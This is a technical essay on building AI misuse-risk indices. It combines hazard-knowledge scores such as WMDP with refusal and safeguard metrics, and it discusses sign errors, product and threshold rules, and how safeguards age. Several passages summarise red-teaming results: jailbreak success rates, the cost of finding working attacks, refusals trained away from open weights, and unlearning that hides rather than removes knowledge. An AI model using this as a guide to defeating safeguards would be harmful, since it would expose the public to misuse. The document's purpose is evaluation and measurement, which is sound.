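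Questionnaire designers use correlations, often with good reason, to find items they scored backward. Someone who agrees with "I enjoy large parties" will probably disagree with "I avoid crowds", because both answers reflect how outgoing the person is. Statisticians call such items effect indicators because one trait produces all the answers. A strong negative correlation between two such items is good evidence that they measure the trait in opposite directions.

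Hazard knowledge and refusal training each separately affect how dangerous a model is. Statisticians call such variables cause indicators, and they can have any correlation with each other. For example, a chemical warehouse has more fuel than a garden shed and also more sprinklers, so fuel and sprinklers may be strongly correlated across many buildings. Fuel still makes a fire worse, and an inspector who gave both a positive sign in a fire-safety score would reward buildings for storing fuel.

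Whether an index has a sign error depends on how safety changes when only a model's hazard knowledge changes. But models also differ in size, training data and refusal training, so a correlation across them does not isolate the effect of knowledge. If large companies train their most knowledgeable models hardest to refuse, knowledge and refusal rates will correlate positively, even if more knowledge alone would make a model less safe.

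Correlations suggest the wrong sign for WMDP mainly when the other metrics in the suite rise with capability. If the other metrics measure jailbreak resistance, correlations may suggest the right sign. In the 2024 data, both jailbreak resistance and inverted WMDP scores fell as capability rose. If capability were the only link between them, inverted biology scores would correlate at about 0.25 to 0.37 with the three jailbreak tests, which would appear to support inverting the scores. But these correlations depend on the models in the sample and could disappear once capable models have better safeguards.

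Correlations also can't reveal a sign error shared by every metric in a group. Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity hazard-knowledge accuracies should correlate positively, so if a builder inverts only two of them, the third will correlate negatively with those two. If the builder forgets to invert any of them, all the correlations stay positive and alpha is the same as if all three had been inverted correctly.

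Comparisons between versions of one base model are also safer if general ability stays about the same, but the builder still has to decide what the index rewards.

### A reversed scale in political psychology

In political science, a sign error survived peer review. In 2012, the *American Journal of Political Science* published a paper by Brad Verhulst, Lindon Eaves and Peter Hatemi on how personality traits relate to political attitudes. *Erratum to "Correlation not Causation"*, which the journal published in 2016, reports that they had read the direction of the political scale backward. They had described people who score high on social desirability, a tendency to give answers that make oneself look good, as more liberal, when these people were more conservative.

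According to Retraction Watch, which quotes the erratum, two other researchers, Steven Ludeke and Stig Rasmussen, wrote a manuscript that first pointed out the possible error. The paper's authors found the cause only after they returned to the original copies of the data, which came from two separate studies, one in the United States and one in Australia.

The same mistake affected a 2010 paper by an overlapping group of authors. *Corrigendum to the nature of the relationship between personality* tells readers to swap "conservatism" and "liberalism" wherever that paper interprets a link with one of the personality variables. In *Correction*, a notice for a third paper, Hatemi and Verhulst replace the sentence that explains the direction of the attitude scores.

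The corrigendum also explains why the reversed result hadn't looked strange. The main trait in the 2010 paper was psychoticism, from a personality test by Hans Eysenck. Its questions include "Would you like other people to be afraid of you?", which suggests an authoritarian outlook. Researchers usually find that authoritarianism goes with conservatism, so a link between psychoticism and conservatism seemed plausible.

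Readers can find a plausible explanation whether a safety index ranks the models with the most hazard knowledge highest or lowest. They might attribute a high ranking to capable companies also taking the most care, or a low ranking to the models' greater knowledge of weapons. Both may be true, so a plausible explanation for the ranking is poor evidence that the formula is right.

Reversing a whole scale flips the sign of its correlation with every other variable but doesn't change the strength of those correlations or the scale's internal consistency. The mistake in the political papers therefore didn't affect the size of their correlations. It was in what the numbers meant, so finding its source required going back to the original data.

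### Write down the direction of every metric

The simplest protection is for the builder to declare each metric's direction, with a reason, before looking at how the metrics correlate. The declaration should also state whether someone has already inverted the data. For an index of safety from misuse that allows for safeguards failing, some entries might look like this:

| Possible input | A higher imported value means | Already inverted? | Effect on safety | Treatment |
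|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP accuracy from a developer's report | The model knows more hazardous facts | No | Lower | Invert |
| WMDP score from the *Safetywashing* data | The model knows fewer hazardous facts | Yes | Higher | Keep |
| Attack success rate | Attacks succeed more often | No | Lower | Invert |
| Refusal rate on harmful requests | The model declines more of them | No | Higher | Keep |

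The "effect on safety" column requires the builder to state what the index is for, while the direction field in a test's settings file does not.

The OECD handbook's ten-step checklist supports this order of work. Builders define what the index measures in the first step and study the correlations in the fourth. For the fourth step, the handbook recommends comparing the statistical structure of the data with the original framework and discussing any differences. A negative correlation between inverted WMDP accuracy and TruthfulQA is one such difference. The builder can leave the signs as they are and explain that the correlation is negative because both raw scores rise with capability.

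A declaration can itself be wrong, and software may not follow it. The remaining checks are for those failures.

### Change one score and watch the index

Raising one model's raw accuracy and recomputing the index, the earlier check for a sign error, also tests the software. Suppose WMDP has a weight of 0.2 and the builder raises the accuracy by 0.10. If the formula inverts the score once, the index should fall by 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02. If the formula also corrects for guessing, the index should fall by about 0.027. A rise means the software either failed to invert the score or inverted it twice. If the index doesn't change, the software may be leaving out the metric or reading an old copy of the file.

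The test should start as early in the process as possible, ideally by changing some of the model's recorded answers from wrong to right. A builder might import a column that someone else has already inverted, mistake it for raw accuracy, and invert it again. Raising a number in that column would then lower the index as expected, so the test would miss the error. Changing the answers would reveal it, because the number in the column would fall and the index would rise.

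Someone with only the published percentages can't change the answers but can compare a model's score with its raw accuracy reported elsewhere. If another laboratory reports 85% for a model and the imported column has 15%, the column is almost certainly inverted. A gap between 85% and 70% is harder to interpret, because the testers may have used different questions or ways of collecting answers. Checking several models helps, especially ones with very high or very low accuracy, since inversion barely changes a score near 50%.

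This test is quick, and software can run it on every metric whenever someone edits the index. It shows whether the calculation matches the declared direction, but people still have to settle by argument whether that direction suits the construct.

### Compare a model with its unlearned version

Unlearning provides a test of the sign with real models. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP biology accuracy by 32.5 points with little effect on its general ability. If the biology score has a weight of 0.2 and the other inputs stay fixed, an index that inverts the score should rise by 0.065, and one that adds it will fall by the same amount.

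The sign depends on what happens when only the knowledge changes, and unlearning tests this much more directly than a correlation across 26 unrelated models does. But unlearning can have side effects. A damaged model may produce gibberish when someone asks for help with a weapon, which counts as a failed attack. The index could then rise because the attack success rate fell, even if WMDP has the wrong sign.

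To separate the two effects, the builder can first recalculate the index with the new WMDP score and the original model's other results, then recalculate it with all the new results. If the index falls in the first calculation and rises in the second, the new WMDP score lowers the index and the other new results more than offset the drop.

The expected direction depends on the construct, so the builder needs to write that direction down before running the comparison. Otherwise, either result will be easy to justify afterward.

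### Publish the ranks under each convention

Sometimes people understand the formula but disagree about the construct. The builder can then choose one convention for the official ranking and publish the rankings under the others beside it. The OECD handbook recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis for choices such as weights, rescaling and which indicators to include. Its list of seven things to vary doesn't include a metric's direction, so the builder of a safety index has to add it.

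To show how much such choices can matter, the handbook ranks 23 countries on technology using three ways of combining the same indicators. South Korea comes fifth with a weighted average, ninth with a method that compares countries in pairs, and 16th with a geometric mean. A reader who saw only the weighted average could not tell how much Korea's rank depends on the method.

To summarize the differences in one number, the handbook gives a formula for the average shift in rank across M countries:

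R = (1/M) · Σ |reference rank − new rank|

Between the weighted average and the geometric mean, the 23 countries move by an average of about three places. The same formula works for AI models. For the four invented models from the previous section, with inversion as the reference, the results are:

| Model | Rank if inverted | Rank if omitted | Rank if added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
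| C | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| **Average shift from inverted** | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The largest possible average shift for four models is 2, which happens when the whole ranking is reversed. The individual ranks matter as well, because one model can move much further than the average. Model B stays second under every convention, so a buyer considering it can ignore the dispute, but model C's rank depends on the convention.

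The builder shouldn't try to resolve the dispute by averaging the inverted and added indices. With weight w on the hazard score h and mean protective score p, the average is

½[(1 − w)p + w(1 − h)] + ½[(1 − w)p + wh] = (1 − w)p + w/2

The models rank exactly as they would if the builder had left out the hazard score. This is a third convention, which gives hazard knowledge no weight, rather than a compromise between the two sides.

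The Joint Research Centre has since built many of the handbook's recommendations into its *COIN Tool* software. A spreadsheet is enough for three columns of ranks, as long as the builder also publishes the raw scores and their declared directions. Readers who disagree with the chosen construct can then change the sign themselves.

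## Combining knowledge with safeguards instead of averaging them

Averaging can hide a model's hazardous knowledge even when the knowledge score has the right sign. Suppose a model answers every question on a weapons-knowledge test correctly and has perfect scores on four protective metrics. An equally weighted index that inverts the knowledge score gives it (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.80. A second model scores 0.25 on the weapons test by guessing, which inverts to 0.75, and also scores 0.75 on each protective metric. Its index is 0.75, so the model with the perfect weapons-knowledge score ranks as safer.

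Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, calls this compensatory masking. His subject is software that reads invoices and bank statements, where thousands of correctly read words can hide one wrong amount, but his short proof covers any weighted average. Take a score

S = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_Kq_K

with at least two parts, each between 0 and 1, and positive weights that add up to 1. Pick one critical part, j. System A gets 0 on part j and 1 on everything else, so S(A) = 1 − w_j. System B gets the same value b on every part, so S(B) = b. If b is above 0 but below 1 − w_j, A has the higher total even though it does worse on the critical part.

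The proof uses extreme scores to show that such pairs can exist. It doesn't show how often they occur among real models, but no choice of positive weights rules them out, in the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index or any other weighted average.

For a model behind safeguards, it is reasonable to let refusals offset some hazardous knowledge, but an average gives refusals the same value regardless of how much of that knowledge the model has. If inverted knowledge has a weight of 0.2 and refusals have 0.8, one extra point of refusals always cancels four points of knowledge. Refusals therefore raise the score of a model with no hazardous knowledge to withhold as much as they raise an expert-level model's.

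### Multiplying knowledge by leakage

The simplest rule that avoids a fixed exchange rate is a product:

risk = h × (1 − s)

Here h is the hazard-knowledge score, s is safeguard strength (the share of harmful requests that the safeguards stop), and 1 − s is leakage. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, uses a rule of this kind. It multiplies accuracy on the WMDP biology questions by the rate at which a model complies with dangerous requests, and calls the result "effective dangerous capabilities".

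These are the results for the four invented models used earlier, with their protective scores as s:

| Model | h | s | Risk with safeguards | Risk if s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.085 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.077 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.060 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.176 | 0.80 |

With safeguards in place, D is the riskiest model. Its risk is about twice that of A, which scores slightly higher on hazard knowledge but leaks hazardous information less than half as often. A becomes riskier than D once all safeguards lose about 65% of their strength, and it is the riskiest model when there are no safeguards.

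The last column is the worst case for a model with published weights, since other people can train its refusals away. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer can no longer monitor the model's use, filter its output or withdraw it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.ai, an open-weight developer.

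The difference between the two risk columns is h × s, which is 0.765 for A and 0.24 for C. FAR.AI calls this difference the safety gap. If two models refuse equally often, the one that knows more has the larger gap. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports that the gap widened with size in two model families ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The formula predicts at least part of that increase, since larger models usually know more.

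Setting s to 0 while leaving h unchanged assumes that h measures everything the model knows, which may be wrong after unlearning. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning can hide hazardous knowledge without removing it, and they recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it after further training. If model C had been through unlearning and others could restore its accuracy to 0.70, its risk as an open model would be 0.70, well above B's.

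Leaving hazardous text out of the training data lowers h more durably. Tse and colleagues count it among the strongest defenses now available for open models, although a model trained this way can still use hazardous information that somebody supplies. For published weights, a lasting cut in h matters more than a high refusal rate, and the product reflects this because it equals h when s is 0.

The product also assumes that a model's knowledge of an answer is unrelated to its willingness to give that answer. Imagine 100 harmful requests. Model A knows the answers to 85 and complies with 10. If the 10 are spread evenly, about 8.5 of its replies contain real help, which is the 0.085 in the table. If A knows the answers to all 10, the figure is 10, and if all 10 fall among the 15 it doesn't know, the figure is zero. In general, the true share lies between these limits:

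max(0, h − s) ≤ risk ≤ min(h, 1 − s)

The range is 0 to 0.10 for A, 0 to 0.14 for B, 0 to 0.20 for C and 0.02 to 0.22 for D. Because the ranges overlap, h and s alone can't establish that C is safer than A, even though C has the lower product. If a developer trains its model hardest on the most dangerous topics, the remaining leaks might be mainly on milder ones, and the product would then overstate the danger.

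The rule needs a compliance rate, which measures how often the model tries to answer, rather than an attack success rate (ASR). Ignorance also lowers the ASR, so multiplying the ASR by h counts ignorance twice. If the ASR equals h(1 − s), the result is h²(1 − s). Model A's risk is then 0.072 and Model C's is 0.018, a ratio of four to one, whereas the correct product gives 1.4 to one.

Bowen and colleagues measured compliance in the earlier chemistry comparison, so the rule can be applied to their figures. The product of accuracy and compliance is between 0.35 and 0.375 for GPT-4o and below 0.113 for o1, which knew about as much chemistry. The accuracies only approximate what each model knew, because Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards.

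### Grading the replies

A tester can avoid the independence assumption by sending a model harmful requests and grading how much help comes back. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, do this with 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 fields, including chemistry, medicine and law. They score the harm in each reply as

S = H · R · (E + N) / 8

H is the severity of the request, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers, so a refusal scores 0 however much the model knows. E rates how completely someone could carry out the instructions, and N rates how much the reply adds to what is already public, both from 1 to 4. For a request of severity 4, a complete set of instructions (E = 4) that mostly repeats public information (N = 1) scores 4 × 1 × 5/8 = 2.5.

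The formula deliberately multiplies its parts. Severity sets the most harm a reply could do, a refusal reduces it to zero, and the content of any other reply determines how much of the maximum remains. If the formula added these parts, a model that refused could still get a harm score above zero because someone had asked it for something very harmful.

Splitting harm into parts also made human judgments more consistent. Three doctoral candidates rated replies to 173 questions, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Alpha was 0.568 for overall harmfulness, 0.811 for E, 0.768 for N and 0.832 for the combined score.

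The formula still averages E and N, so a complete recipe that anyone could find online (E = 4, N = 1) gets the same score as a new idea that nobody could carry out (E = 1, N = 4). Because E and N start at 1, a useless reply to a request of severity 5 scores 1.25, while the most complete and novel reply to a request of severity 1 scores only 1.

Graded replies are good evidence about a model as users encounter it, but poor evidence about the same model after its safeguards have failed, because a refusal scores zero regardless of what the model could have written. An index of the danger from published or stolen weights therefore still needs a separate measure of knowledge.

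*SciHazard* also gives a reason to doubt that multiple-choice accuracy captures all the relevant knowledge. Research agents, which search for sources and use tools, had harm scores 32.3% higher on average than ordinary language models. A model with a modest h could therefore become more dangerous as part of an agent without any change in its own knowledge.

### Requiring safeguards above a set level of knowledge

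Companies more often use thresholds than products. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of twelve developers, and one common element is a level of capability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new mitigations. For a hazard-knowledge score, the rule could be

acceptable if h < h* or s ≥ s*

where h* is the level of knowledge at which safeguards become necessary and s* is the strength they must then have.

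Bowen and colleagues illustrate a rule like this with arbitrary thresholds of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance. o1 exceeds only the accuracy threshold, so its safeguards are enough for a controlled service. GPT-4o exceeds both and needs stronger safeguards, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro exceed neither. If the accuracy threshold had been 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 55%, would have been classed with o1.

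With h* = 0.60 and s* = 0.80, the rule accepts the invented models A, B and C and rejects D. It assumes that danger changes sharply at these thresholds, which is unlikely. D fails with a safeguard score of 0.78. It would pass with 0.80, although its product would fall only from 0.176 to 0.160. The rule also doesn't rank the three models that pass.

A model that fails the gate can't make up for it with high scores elsewhere. Lonkar recommends such gates for critical errors. He would compare the limit with an upper confidence bound on the error rate, because a test is only a sample. If a model complies with 16 of 100 dangerous requests, its measured rate is under the 20% limit, but the upper 95% bound is about 23%, so it should fail.

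A perfect test result needs the same treatment. When a model refuses all n requests in a test, the upper bound on its leakage is

U = 1 − α^(1/n)

with α = 0.05 for 95% confidence. For 400 requests, U is about 0.75%. Showing that leakage is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a failure. This holds only if the requests are a random sample of those the model will face, and an attacker will look for the ones most likely to work.

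Published commitments are usually less exact than these formulas. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' policies, concludes that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide or to check whether it has kept them. A numerical rule could set the danger threshold in the wrong place, but outsiders could check whether the company had followed it.

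When a model's weights are published, s may fall to 0, and the rule then accepts the model only if h is below h*. Model B, with h = 0.55, would pass even with no working safeguards. Tse and colleagues argue that capability thresholds should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because no filter or access limit will reduce the remaining risk. Lowering h* to 0.50 for open models would rule out B.

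Tse and colleagues sort open models into three zones. A developer can publish the full weights of a green model, restricts or stages the release of a yellow one, for example by giving it to vetted researchers first, and suspends the release of a red one. They give no numerical formula for the boundaries but recommend an overall judgment that weighs the model's capability, likely users and setting against society's ability to withstand misuse. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one country or year but not in another.

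The Global Risk Index, from the research organization RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also uses colors. It covers AI tools for biology, such as programs that design proteins. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, calls these tools "a different threat surface to LLMs". Many of them take biological data instead of plain-language requests, so a refusal rate would mean little.

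The index considers a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, according to Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. Availability fills part of the role that s has for a language model, because it concerns who can obtain the capability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of 57 advanced tools were rated red and 15 amber. An amber rating calls for a case-by-case assessment, which leaves the final decision to people.

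### Keeping knowledge and safeguards on separate axes

A builder can also keep the scores separate and plot each model as a point, with knowledge on one axis and safeguards on the other. This requires no index weights and no assumption about independence. Readers who care about a model served with its safeguards in place can look at both axes, and those who worry about stolen model weights can look mainly at knowledge.

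The plot ranks two models only when one has both less hazardous knowledge and stronger safeguards. Among the invented models, B and C are each better than D on both counts. The other four pairs involve a trade-off, so the plot leaves them unranked.

The two pairs that it does rank are useful for checking an index. Any formula in which knowledge increases danger and safeguards reduce it must put B and C ahead of D. The average that adds h without inverting it puts D ahead of C (0.784 against 0.700), even though C has less hazard knowledge and a higher refusal rate. If an index built from only these two scores produces a reversal like this, one of the scores has the wrong sign for an index of misuse danger.

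Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform reports both separate scores and a combined one. It covers models from 15 developers in four areas: cyber offense, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, which means an AI system escaping human direction. Each model gets a Capability Score and a Safety Score in each area, and a Risk Index combines them. In the year up to the platform's first report, on the third quarter of 2025, the highest Risk Index rose in all four:

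| Area | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Cyber offense | 31% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

These are rises in a cumulative maximum, the highest value any model has reached so far. It can't fall, and one high-risk release can raise it, so it doesn't show whether the typical model became riskier. In Concordia's breakdown by model family, GPT and Claude kept low Risk Indices throughout, while DeepSeek's and Qwen's rose and then fell in three of the four areas.

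Concordia's summary of its findings gives no formula for the Risk Index, so the percentages are hard to interpret. If the index were a product, a 38% rise could mean that knowledge rose from 0.60 to 0.83 with safeguards unchanged, or that leakage rose from 0.20 to 0.276 with knowledge unchanged. The separate scores would show which had happened. In the 2025 report, models that reason before answering had much higher Capability Scores than other models but about the same Safety Scores, which suggests that growing capability was an important cause of the rise.

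The platform also identifies a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. For the invented models, these are A and D. The name could mislead, because a model on the frontier is not necessarily among the most dangerous. The most capable model is always on it, however good its safeguards are, and so is the model with the weakest safeguards, even if it has no hazardous knowledge.

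In 2025 Concordia found that open-weight and proprietary models were broadly similar in both capability and safety, though the most capable were mostly proprietary. In 2026 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that open models were a few months behind the frontier in capability and far behind it in safety. A two-axis plot would show this change as the two groups moving apart on the safety axis, while a combined index would show only that risk had risen.

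### The geometric mean

A builder can also take a weighted geometric mean of inverted knowledge and safeguard strength:

G = (1 − h)^w × s^(1 − w)

With equal weights, the invented models score 0.75 (C), 0.62 (B), 0.39 (D) and 0.37 (A). Model A ranks last despite having the best safeguards, because its inverted knowledge score is only 0.15. When the knowledge weight w is 0.2, A is again ahead of D, by 0.63 to 0.59. Their order switches when w is about one-third.

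Under the product h(1 − s), a model is harmless if it knows nothing dangerous or never leaks, whereas the geometric mean requires both. An expert model with perfect safeguards therefore gets G = 0, the worst possible score. So does a model that knows nothing and refuses nothing, although neither model would give the public any dangerous help.

This could suit an index meant to reward two layers of defense, each of which should hold if the other fails. It works badly for models with published weights. Setting s to 0 gives every model a score of 0, so the index can't distinguish A from C when the difference in their knowledge matters most.

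The formula also magnifies small differences among very knowledgeable models. If accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.95, inverted knowledge falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and with equal weights G falls by 29%. An ordinary average of the same two scores would fall by 2.5 points. Since such close accuracies may differ only by sampling error, a builder who uses the geometric mean needs to publish margins of error with it.

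### How safeguard scores age

Once a developer has released a model, the knowledge in its weights stays fixed, but its safeguards face new attacks and sometimes get updates. The result of any rule that uses s therefore holds only as of the date s was measured. The product is especially sensitive to changes in s, because s is often close to 1, where a small fall can multiply the leakage.

In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional*, Pal (2026) sent 12 models the same harmful requests in plain form and then in a form meant to defeat refusals. The attack success rate rose from 1.8% to 12.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 1.8% to 9.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each figure is taken as leakage, the product of knowledge and leakage becomes almost seven times as large for DeepSeek-V3 and about five times as large for Gemini. An average that gives safeguards a weight of 0.8 would fall by only about 0.08 and 0.06.

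The 12 models ranked almost the same on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so a plain test may be adequate for ranking safeguards even though it greatly understates leakage. This finding needs confirmation on current systems, because Pal worked alone, most of the models are old, and he ran the small ones in a compressed form that may have weakened them.

In both model families that Pal compared, larger models resisted attack better. For Qwen2.5, attacks succeeded 70.8% of the time against the smallest version and 12.6% against the largest. Hazard knowledge usually rises with size, so the largest model in a family can be the safest when offered as a service with safeguards, but the most dangerous if those safeguards are removed.

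FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures safeguards by the estimated cost of finding an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. The cost was under $300 for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost above $14,000.

These results mean that s depends on who is using the model. A model might refuse nearly everything an ordinary user asks, but s is below 0.25 for someone who has spent enough to find an attack of this kind. With h at 0.85, the risk would then exceed 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 0.64. A builder has to state which attacker the index assumes and when the tests took place. FAR.AI describes its results as a floor and plans to raise its standard as attacks improve.

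Ageing is a reason to retest s and publish the test dates, but not a reason to prefer an average to a product, because both use the same outdated value. The average responds less when s changes, so the index looks stable while the danger grows.

### The case for a single number

One argument for a single number is that some readers need a ranking, such as a hospital buying a model or an official deciding which models to inspect first. A plot that leaves four of six pairs undecided doesn't give them one. If the builder doesn't combine the scores, readers will do it themselves, each with different weights. The agreement figures in *SciHazard* give this argument some support, since experts were much less consistent when they judged harm as a whole than when a formula combined their separate ratings. But those experts were judging individual replies, and ranking entire models may be different.

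Lonkar accepts composite scores only for ranking systems that have already passed the tests on critical points. For the invented models, the 60% and 20% thresholds would first remove D, and the product would then rank the others C, B, A. This addresses the main objection to averages, because D stays excluded however high its total.

A single number can also allow for the chance that safeguards fail. If f is the probability that they fail completely, the expected risk is

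risk = (1 − f) × h(1 − s) + f × h = h × (1 − (1 − f)s)

When f = 0, this is the product for a guarded service. When f = 1, it is the hazard-knowledge score alone, which is the worst case for published weights. At f = 0.1, the risks are 0.16 for A, 0.12 for B, 0.08 for C and 0.24 for D.

Nobody can measure f well, so the formula's precise result depends on a guess. The builder can publish how much the guess affects the ranking. For these four models, the order stays the same for every f below about 0.65, so someone who puts the chance of failure at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% can use the same ranking. If f is higher than that, or if the developer has published the weights, A replaces D as the riskiest model.
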